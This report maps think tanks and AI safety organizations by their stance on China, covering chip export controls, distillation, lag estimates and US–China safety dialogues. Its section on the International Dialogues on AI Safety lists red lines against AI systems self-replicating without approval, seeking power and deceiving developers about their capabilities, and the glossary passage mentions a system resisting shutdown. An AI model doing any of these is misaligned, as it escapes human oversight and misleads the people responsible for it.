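# Think tanks and AI safety organizations by their stance on China

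## What the organizations disagree about and how to place them

Think tanks and safety organizations that study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly share the same worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that its operators could lose control of it, but they disagree about China. Chinese companies are the main rivals of the leading American ones, so any proposal to slow AI down or test it more rigorously raises the question of what China would do in the meantime.

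The organizations fall roughly into four kinds. Control advocates want the United States to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, or AI models. Dialogue conveners bring American or other Western experts together with Chinese experts to discuss AI risks. Treaty campaigners want international prohibitions, a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or a binding treaty. China-watching groups translate and analyse Chinese policy and research, and often make no recommendations. Critics call some control advocates "hawks", a label that conveys the critic's opinion but little about the policy.

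### Why one worry leads to opposite policies

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that capacity, and one that left out either of them might not achieve much.

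If American companies stop for six months to test a new generation of models and Chinese companies carry on, the Chinese companies close the gap by up to six months, or take the lead if the gap was smaller than that. President Trump has used this argument against any regulation of AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Control advocates who care about safety draw a more constructive conclusion from the same reasoning. A company that stops to test loses some of its lead, so a longer lead can allow more caution, and withholding chips is one way to lengthen it.

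Their opponents start from the same six-month lead. They argue that if Washington and Beijing each keep going for fear of the other, safety work gets only the time the competition leaves over. A longer American lead doesn't fix this on its own, since American companies also race one another and may use the lead to go faster. Chip restrictions may also push China to build its own chips, and they give Chinese officials reason to see any proposal for joint restraint as a plan to keep China behind. On this view, both countries have to slow down together, which requires an agreement or at least a conversation.

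These disagreements rest on how people rank the possible outcomes. In a simple model, each government chooses either to race or to hold back. A government that most wants to come first and most fears coming second will race whatever its rival does, either to win or to avoid losing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise alone is worth little. But a government that expects a race to end with nobody in control of the systems prefers joint restraint even to winning, and races only because it fears that the other side will. This is an assurance game, in which good information about what the rival is doing can be enough to change the result. Which game the two countries are in depends partly on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about that. It also depends on what the leaders of both countries believe, which may differ from what the experts think.

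### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It comes from specialised chips, which companies can buy or rent. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones. *Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. A rule that covers only shipments doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre, because the company hasn't imported anything.

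Besides chips, another route to a strong model is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can pass on capabilities without access to the stronger model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. ABC News reports in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. China accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

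*Track II* talks are unofficial meetings between private experts. In *Track 1.5* talks, officials also take part, but in a personal capacity, so what they say doesn't commit their governments. *Red lines* are specific AI capabilities or uses that states would agree never to permit, such as a system that copies itself across computers without human approval. *Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. This is hard for AI because a forbidden training run can look from outside like any other work in a data centre, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Large stocks of chips are easier to find and count, so compute matters a great deal to treaty campaigners, who would count everyone's chips, as well as to control advocates.

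### Official moves and contacts since 2022

- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them, and in most cases presumed that it would refuse. It has revised the rules repeatedly since.
- **November 2023.** Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China came, despite objections in Britain to its invitation, and joined the United States in endorsing the summit's declaration on AI risks.
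- **May 2024.** American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **January 2026.** The Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, case by case. Before that it had presumed refusal.
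- **May 2026.** Trump visited Beijing. He and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **September 2026.** Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
- **November 2026.** The two presidents met again in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.

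The September announcement is the most substantial of these, but it gives few details. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the new body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and set its next meeting for "by November". It adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), omits the term "super intelligence" and puts the next round in November. Both accounts mention a "next" meeting, which suggests that the governments count some of their pre-summit talks as the first.

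In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trading testing methods would move officials past general statements about risk, but so far this is only one side's expectation.

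On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this, so for now the understanding rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained publicly how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major.

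English-language coverage of November describes the summit and Bessent's remarks but no separate session, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself met that month. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced a dialogue, a channel and an oral understanding, but there was no public sign of a joint test, an agreed definition of an incident or a limit on any model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

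On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that raised scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, though Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips.

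### Two questions instead of one scale

Stances on China don't fit on a single line from tough to soft, though people often rank organizations that way. In November, the Trump administration tightened controls and pursued safety talks within a week, and a single line has no place for a government that does both. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, described the American aim as managing risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage.

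It works better to ask separately whether an organization wants tighter limits on China's compute and whether it wants to negotiate limits on AI or hold safety talks with China. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four combinations.

| | Asks for negotiated limits or safety talks | Does not ask for them |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks for tighter limits on China's compute** | Anthropic | Institute for Progress |
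| **Does not ask for them** | Safe AI Forum | METR |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose China work focuses on chips, published papers in late 2025 against selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The Safe AI Forum organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Western and Chinese scientists have signed joint statements on red lines. It does not address chip policy. Anthropic is an AI company, not a think tank, but its record is unusually clear on both chip restrictions and cooperation with China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay for keeping the restrictions and also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reports. METR evaluates what AI models can do and has published almost nothing about China.

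To keep the answers comparable, we count opposition to relaxing controls as a yes to the first question, because much of the argument in 2026 has been about whether to loosen them. Support for a treaty that would cap compute in every country does not count, since the question concerns limits on China that do not apply to the United States. Proposals that qualify under the second question range from an emergency telephone line to a verified ban on superintelligence, so a yes needs a note of what the organization is asking for. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University has a position near the modest end. She told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that a formal agreement may be "near impossible" and that Trump and Xi need only "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

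"Does not ask" is the least informative answer because it can mean silence or opposition. METR is silent on chip controls and AI treaties. A free-market institute with a detailed argument that chip controls are harmful and AI treaties are worse would get the same answer, but it would be a mistake to treat the two organizations as allies.

### What counts as evidence

An organization's position is what it has put its name to, including written recommendations, testimony a representative gives to a legislature on its behalf, and programmes. A group that spends its budget year after year on meetings with Chinese scientists has shown what it wants, even if it never publishes a formal position. The date of the evidence also matters, because a 2023 paper defending the original controls is poor evidence of what its publisher thinks about H200 licences or rented chips.

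An organization's reputation doesn't count as evidence of its stance, and neither does the opinion of one employee. Large think tanks employ people who disagree with each other, and many take no institutional position. For example, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that armies need clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, but this shows only Liao's own view. Hosting other people's views is also weak evidence. The Brookings Institution published the summary by Tanner and colleagues of a July 2026 meeting on AI governance, but the participants spoke under a rule that keeps their names out of the record, so their remarks can't be used to infer Brookings' position. A regular programme of talks with Chinese counterparts is stronger evidence, because someone has to decide to keep paying for it.

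### Same policy, different reasons

Two organizations can give the same answer in the grid for reasons that will eventually lead them to disagree. Organizations support chip controls for at least three different reasons.

Safety-motivated supporters want time, because they think a slower Chinese programme lets the leading companies test more and rush less. Security-motivated supporters want to keep a military or intelligence advantage, and would want it even if every AI system behaved perfectly. Bessent argues largely in these terms. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Protectionist supporters want to keep the business at home. Global Times reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American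 companies build data centres overseas. That position is at least partly protectionist, since it would shut out friendly countries as well as China.

The reasons are easy to confuse because supporters mix them, sometimes in one paragraph. A practical way to separate them is to ask what would make a supporter give up the policy. Someone motivated by safety should be willing to trade some controls for an agreement that both sides could verify. Someone motivated by security would consider that a bad trade unless the agreement also covered military uses. A protectionist might lift the controls if sales brought in enough money, or keep them against an ally with a good safety record because the ally is a competitor.

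Supporters of talks divide in a similar way. Some fear an accident that neither government wants, and some companies and officials hope that friendlier relations will reopen a market.

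## Policy organizations that argue for chip export controls

Most American think tanks that want to keep advanced AI chips out of China cite security and economic reasons. They say better chips would strengthen China's armed forces, surveillance and AI companies. The argument that chip controls also make AI safer comes more often from AI companies and people who work on catastrophic risk. Few of the think tanks have made this safety argument, though it is easy to attribute it to them because both arguments support the same rules for now.

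Much of what these organizations published in 2026 responds to a change in the Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the earlier limits. As Lawfare recounts, the administration reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it announced that it would also permit sales of the far more powerful H200.

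### What each organization asks for

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, has published the most complete set of proposals. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Hudson senior fellow Feith (2026) asked Congress to pass six bills. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip sales into law and make the Commerce Department certify sensitive licences to Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in safeguards against smuggling. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips. The other two deal with distillation and with the equipment that subsidised American chip factories may use.

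Feith's reasons are mostly military and political. He describes AI guiding strikes on individual commanders and helping governments track individual citizens, and he wants countries with elections and civil liberties to hold that power. He comes closest to a safety argument when he calls Anthropic's Mythos model a warning about AI in cyberattacks and predicts something similar in biology. He doesn't discuss talks with Beijing, and he sees no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home.

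Feith and two other Hudson fellows were among the 22 people who signed FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter asking congressional leaders to put five similar measures into the annual defence bill. FDD Action is the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. The signers want Washington to treat AI chip exports like arms sales, which Congress can review, and to answer distillation with sanctions. Besides security specialists, they include the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for AI safeguards, and the president of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns to protect domestic producers. Their motives therefore include safety and protectionism as well as security, but the only reasons they give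 in the letter are security and competition. They listed their affiliations for identification only, so the letter does not commit their employers.

The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, concentrates on access to models. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), who directs the institute's AI policy work, told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese companies turn to distillation and theft because they are short of capital, talent and semiconductors. He made no proposal about chip sales, but asked for a government task force on distillation, minimum security standards for AI laboratories, protection for employees who report security holes, and $50–100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. A safety organization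 with no interest in China could support much of this list, but Mahmood justifies it by the race with the Chinese Communist Party. He too leaves out talks with China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) used numerical estimates to argue against the H200 decision. The January 2026 rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half the number that American buyers have bought. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customres, which would let China buy up to 850,000. IFP argued that the exports could also reduce US chip supply. The H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's newer B200, so if memory makers can't raise output, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have 1.7 times the processing power of the exported H200s. This is the worst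 case, since any growth in memory supply would reduce the number of B200s delayed.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) initially proposed narrower controls. Its *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published before the 2022 controls, advised restricting chipmaking equipment first. It called AI chips "not yet a promising target" and warned that restricting them too early would prompt other countries to make their own. By May 2025 both kinds of control existed and CSET's advice had changed. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, told lawmakers to commit more fully to the chip controls because access to advanced chips is the biggest American advantage over China in AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). She considered the controls badly enforced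 but very successful.

RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, has published several views. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He thought the United States would stay ahead anyway, because it owned far more chips and better ones. He advised the government to reinforce controls faster and to use the compute lead to spread AI through the economy, instead of hoping to prevent temporary parity between models. The essay first appeared in ChinaTalk as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

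The Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, is harder to classify. The signers of the June letter cite a report it produced with Strider, an intelligence company, to support their claim about the Chinese army's plans for AI. The citation doesn't show that the project recommends export controls, and nobody signed the letter under its name.

These advocates have mostly not discussed talks with China in recent years. Feith and Mahmood each gave Congress a long account of AI competition with China without mentioning negotiation, and the letter's signers did not mention it in their shorter account either. RAND is a partial exception, since it has analysed the sharing of safety technology with China. Someone lobbying for a chip bill has little reason to bring up diplomacy, but it remains unclear whether there is any agreement for which these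 advocates would trade the controls.

### The safety case, one step at a time

The argument that export controls make AI safer has four steps. First, the most capable models need the most compute. Second, export controls keep compute from Chinese developers. Third, with less compute those developers fall behind, so American developers can slow down for a while and still be first. Fourth, American developers use that time to test their models and fix the problems they find. If any step fails, the controls may still be good for American security, but the argument no longer shows that they make AI safer.

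A simpler version of the argument omits the last two steps. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian, who had objected that calling the controls "AI safety" damages safety work with Chinese colleagues. It argues that the controls are a form of non-proliferation, because danger grows with the number of people who can build powerful systems. It concedes that people who want only a few to control these systems won't agree on who those few should be, and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to support the policy. The weakness of this version is that the controls do nothing to slow the race among American companies.

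#### Does compute limit capability?

A shortage of chips does constrain Chinese AI companies, though less strictly than some control advocates imply. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who in May 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing resources his most severe problem. Feith lists similar complaints from Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Why America Wins*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the strongest version of the claim. In it, China has excellent researchers and steals American secrets but still can't close the gap, because "it all comes down to compute".

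Heim, by contrast, expected Chinese models to be about as good as American ones, with compute deciding how widely each country could use them. If he is right, how much chip controls improve safety depends on the danger. One person using a model to design a pathogen would need only a single Chinese model at parity, which the controls might delay by months. The controls bear more directly on a laboratory that runs a huge number of copies to automate AI research, because total compute matters much more there.

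#### Do the controls limit China's compute?

Estimates of Chinese chip production are so low that China would remain far behind the United States even if they were badly wrong. IFP, in figures that Feith cites, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or roughly 1–2% of the US total of about 6.9 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire signed the June letter and Feith relies on both sets of figures, so the evidence is less independent than the number of citations suggests. But manufacturing data support the estimates. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs an estimated 40–50% more than the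 equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC and reportedly yields about a third as many usable chips.

Chinese state media are more optimistic, with a similar caveat. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose by about a tenth in a year, to 1.12 million wafers. But an industry analyst interviewed in the article calls the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, a bottleneck.

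Smuggling seriously weakens the controls. Feith uses an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is Nvidia's 2022 chip) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of all the compute in China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, as calling the smuggling "just a fact". The fund backs the Chip Security Act because chips that can verify their location would let companies export more with less risk of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that bill 42–0, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export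 Control Regime*.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, and Feith describes a gap in the rules that apparently let their foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best generation, for months. The rule of 16 November is aimed at rentals. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is American, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Puts NVIDIA and Southeast*. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

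Control advocates fought hard against legal sales, but these have mattered much less than they feared. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculated that sales up to the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. But Beijing mostly turned the chips away. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, in January Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, and the government told companies to halt their orders. Kessler testified that American companies had sold only "a small quantity of chips" to China and Hong Kong, according to FDD (2026). Feith suggests that Beijing may want its laboratories to rely on Huawei, may be holding out for Blackwells, or may know that the laboratories already get better chips by other routes.

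#### Can China copy what it can't compute?

Distillation weakens the link between a lead in compute and a lead in time. Mahmood cites Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges between its models and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with the Chinese developer MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. He suggests that copying explains why the best Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, since independent invention would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. That inference is weak, because a constant disadvantage in compute also produces a constant lag, as the arithmetic below shows. Mahmood concedes that how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI is hard to estimate. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, since the thief would get the whole model at once and need chips only to run it.

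Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. In a 2026 post about what the world might look like in 2028, it calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have come close to the frontier only through talent, loopholes and distillation. This may well be true, but it makes the controls hard to argue against, because supporters can take a wide gap as proof that they work and a narrow one as proof that China cheats. Feith similarly takes smuggling as a sign that the policy is having an effect. A Chinese laboratory that matched the frontier with a known, small amount of compute and without copying would be evidence against the controls.

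### What a compute lead is worth in months

Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows fivefold a year, and a follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown k-fold. If that takes L years, then 5^L = k, so

L = ln k / ln 5.

For a threefold disadvantage, this is 1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. For a fivefold disadvantage, which matches the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of supercomputer capacity given earlier, it is exactly a year.

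By the formula, doubling China's compute disadvantage adds about five months to its lag, whatever the starting point. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published in December 2026, estimates that robust enforcement, covering remote access, smuggling and the withdrawal of H200 licences, would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. The whole package would therefore add about five months. Ending smuggling alone, if it really supplies a third of China's compute, would multiply the disadvantage by 1.5 and add three months. The lag also depends on how fast frontier compute grows. If it only tripled each year, a threefold disadvantage would mean a lag of twelve months instead of eight.

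Goujon and Reynolds carry their estimates to 2030 under robust enforcement and under a "transactional" policy, in which China rents American chips through American cloud companies. If compute is still growing fivefold a year by then, their ratios translate into these lags:

| Policy | China's chipmaking expands slowly | China's chipmaking expands fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Transactional** | 5x, or 12 months | 3x, or 8 months |
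| **Robust enforcement** | 17x, or 21 months | 5x, or 12 months |

Enforcement lengthens China's lag by nine months if Chinese chipmaking disappoints and by four if it does well. The difficulty for advocates of controls is that tighter controls may themselves help Chinese chipmaking succeed, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue. In that case, the choice is between weak enforcement with disappointing chipmaking (top left) and tight enforcement with successful chipmaking (bottom right). The lag is twelve months in both, so enforcement gains nothing.

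Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable controls. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports him, since it steered companies towards domestic chips even when Washington was offering better ones. It is therefore more realistic to compare scenarios in which China's chipmaking effort is the same with or without controls than scenarios in which controls increase it, although controls may still bring Huawei some extra customers.

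The calculated lags are longer than the measured ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese) were about four months behind the frontier. Its average for Chinese models since 2023, which Mahmood cites, is seven months. Under the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of a factor of 1.7, and a seven-month lag to a factor of 2.6. Both are well below what the hardware counts suggest.

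A country's lag in chips can differ from its lag in model quality. A model's quality depends on the compute used to develop it, and a country with fewer chips overall can put a larger share of them into its best model. Better algorithms can also shorten the lag. If they triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and followers adopt them at once, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and a threefold disadvantage means a lag of about five months instead of eight. Distillation can shorten the lag further without more chips. Public measurements compare only released models, so they miss any that the leading companies have built but not released. They also cover only how good a model is, and Heim expected the American advantage to show in how many copies a country can run.

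News reports from the second half of 2026 disagree about where the gap between US and Chinese AI is heading. In July, experts in The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* said that new Chinese models were rapidly closing it. By the end of November, a CNBC report cited by Global Times suggested that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen it through 2027.

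### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the controls "have bought us some time" and that the question is how to use it, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Nine months matters much more if the dangerous period falls within them than if it is decades away. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near, and that AI progress has plateaued. The plateau claim is hard to reconcile with the state of the field in December 2026, when Goujon and Reynolds write that models able to build their successors without human help "may be nearing".

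Some of the strongest arguments for controls also favour speed over caution. Alperovitch, of the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House China committee in April 2026 that one country will be first to reach recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems meaningfully speed up their own improvement. He expects that country to gain a compounding advantage that its rivals may never overcome. A government that believed him would want to reach that stage as early as possible and would see each month of testing as a risk. Feith, too, wants America to "innovate aggressively at home". The argument for using the lead to develop AI more cautiously comes mainly from Anthropic. As Goujon and Reynolds summarise it, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China down at the same time.

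The budget for government testing gives a rough idea of how much Washington has used the US lead in AI to work on safety so far. According to Mahmood, CAISI had received $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time employees by April 2026, while its British equivalent had eleven times as much funding. AI companies also test their own models, but they decide themselves when to stop testing.

In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025) describes their request that the institute assess the security capabilities and vulnerabilities of the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for developments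 in the competition. They wanted to avoid "strategic surprise" and secure "enduring U.S. dominance". On 3 June, eleven days after the committee published the request, the Commerce Department announced the institute's conversion into CAISI, which published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September. This timing doesn't show that the letter caused the conversion or the evaluation.

Testing Chinese models can be good safety work. Someone who can find a dangerous capability in a DeepSeek model can find it in an American one, and any future agreement would need people who can test both countries' models. But an office of 20 to 30 people that spends time ranking Chinese models has less time to test American ones, which are more capable and so more likely to be dangerous first.

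### Disagreements among the control advocates

Hsu, Feith's colleague at Hudson, disagrees with him about the H200. Feith describes the decision to allow sales as part of a drift in policy, but Hsu called it sensible in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* (March 2026). He thinks denying China a class of chips is "more like a speed bump than a roadblock", because trained models can run on weaker hardware if there is enough of it, and because electricity, data centres and organization now constrain China more than any one processor does. Hsu would aim the controls at advanced training systems, very large computing clusters, and military and surveillance uses. Three Hudson fellows signed the June letter and Hsu did not, so Feith's view is probably the more common one at Hudson.

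RAND's publications diverge too. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls for a "recalibration of export controls" and more support for American open models, to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its own technology. Another RAND report warns that overly restrictive controls could hollow out American industry now that the United States has no monopoly on the technology, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026). Recalibration would still leave some controls in place. It could resemble the proposal in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which would allow limited sales while preserving America's relative lead in compute. In the formula, that would hold k, and therefore the lag, steady,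 whereas Feith wants to make both as large as possible.

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree less about CSET's recommendations than about whether its work eased or intensified the rivalry with China. Critics see its export control research as a clear attempt to beat China in AI. Defenders respond that CSET generally argued against escalation and that Toner in particular has written a good deal against hawkishness towards China. A more ambivalent view is that the controls at least set China back and, unlike a crash programme, did not directly speed up American AI.

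In its early recommendations, CSET advised against restricting AI chips at that stage and foresaw the reaction that restrictions could provoke. But it also identified chipmaking equipment as a way for the United States and its allies to control who makes advanced chips in future, which Chinese officials would be unlikely to find reassuring. How much difference CSET made depends on whether Washington would have identified this chokepoint without it. Washington probably would have, though perhaps later, because only a few countries make the equipment.

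## Organizations that convene US–China talks on AI safety

After US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years passed without another official meeting on AI, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Unofficial talks continued throughout. Their conveners differ mainly in whom they invite. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University bring together national security specialists, while the Safe AI Forum brings together senior computer scientists. Singapore's government invites scientists, AI companies and government testing institutes.

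| Series | Hosts | Meetings | Who attends | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China Dialogue on AI and International Security | Brookings and Tsinghua | 14 between October 2019 and February 2026 | Security and technology experts | Glossary of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum with Chinese partners | Four with published statements, October 2023 to July 2025 | Senior AI scientists | Signed statements |
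| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Singapore's government | April 2025 and May 2026 | Scientists, companies, government institutes | Singapore Consensus |
| China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese and American groups, including the Asia Society | Three between 2023 and August 2026 | Officials and think tanks | None reported |

### Brookings and Tsinghua

Tsinghua takes part through its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that the two teams meet quietly in neutral countries, with money from private foundations. They occasionally appear in public, as they did at a January 2025 event in Washington that Xu describes in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025).

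CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, a two-day meeting in Munich in February 2026. They discussed what each side means by "loss of control", how to grade AI risks, how groups outside government could misuse AI, and how AI affects nuclear and biological security.

The main joint product is a glossary of AI terms, which the two sides published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It lists separate American and Chinese definitions of each term, so readers can spot differences before the governments sign an agreement. For example, if one side used "loss of control" only for a system that resists being shut down, and the other used it for any serious malfunction, the two governments could promise to report every loss of control and then disagree about whether the first incident counted.

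China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has written on AI terminology. But Li, who has worked at several Chinese research institutes, finds no mechanism that feeds its definitions into the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

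The dialogue also produced a 2026 Brookings report on the risks from non-state actors. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) counts the report as progress. CISS runs a similar series with European experts and held its fifth round in 2026.

### The Safe AI Forum's signed statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produce short public statements signed by named scientists. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua dean Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on AI risks. Li also counts a session in London, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list.

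The Beijing meeting in March 2024 set five red lines. The signers agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power
- help anyone build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its developers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things

Six months later in Venice, the scientists proposed institutions to enforce these red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends that states support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, adopt a Safety Assurance Framework and fund independent research on verification. Under the framework, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross the red lines.

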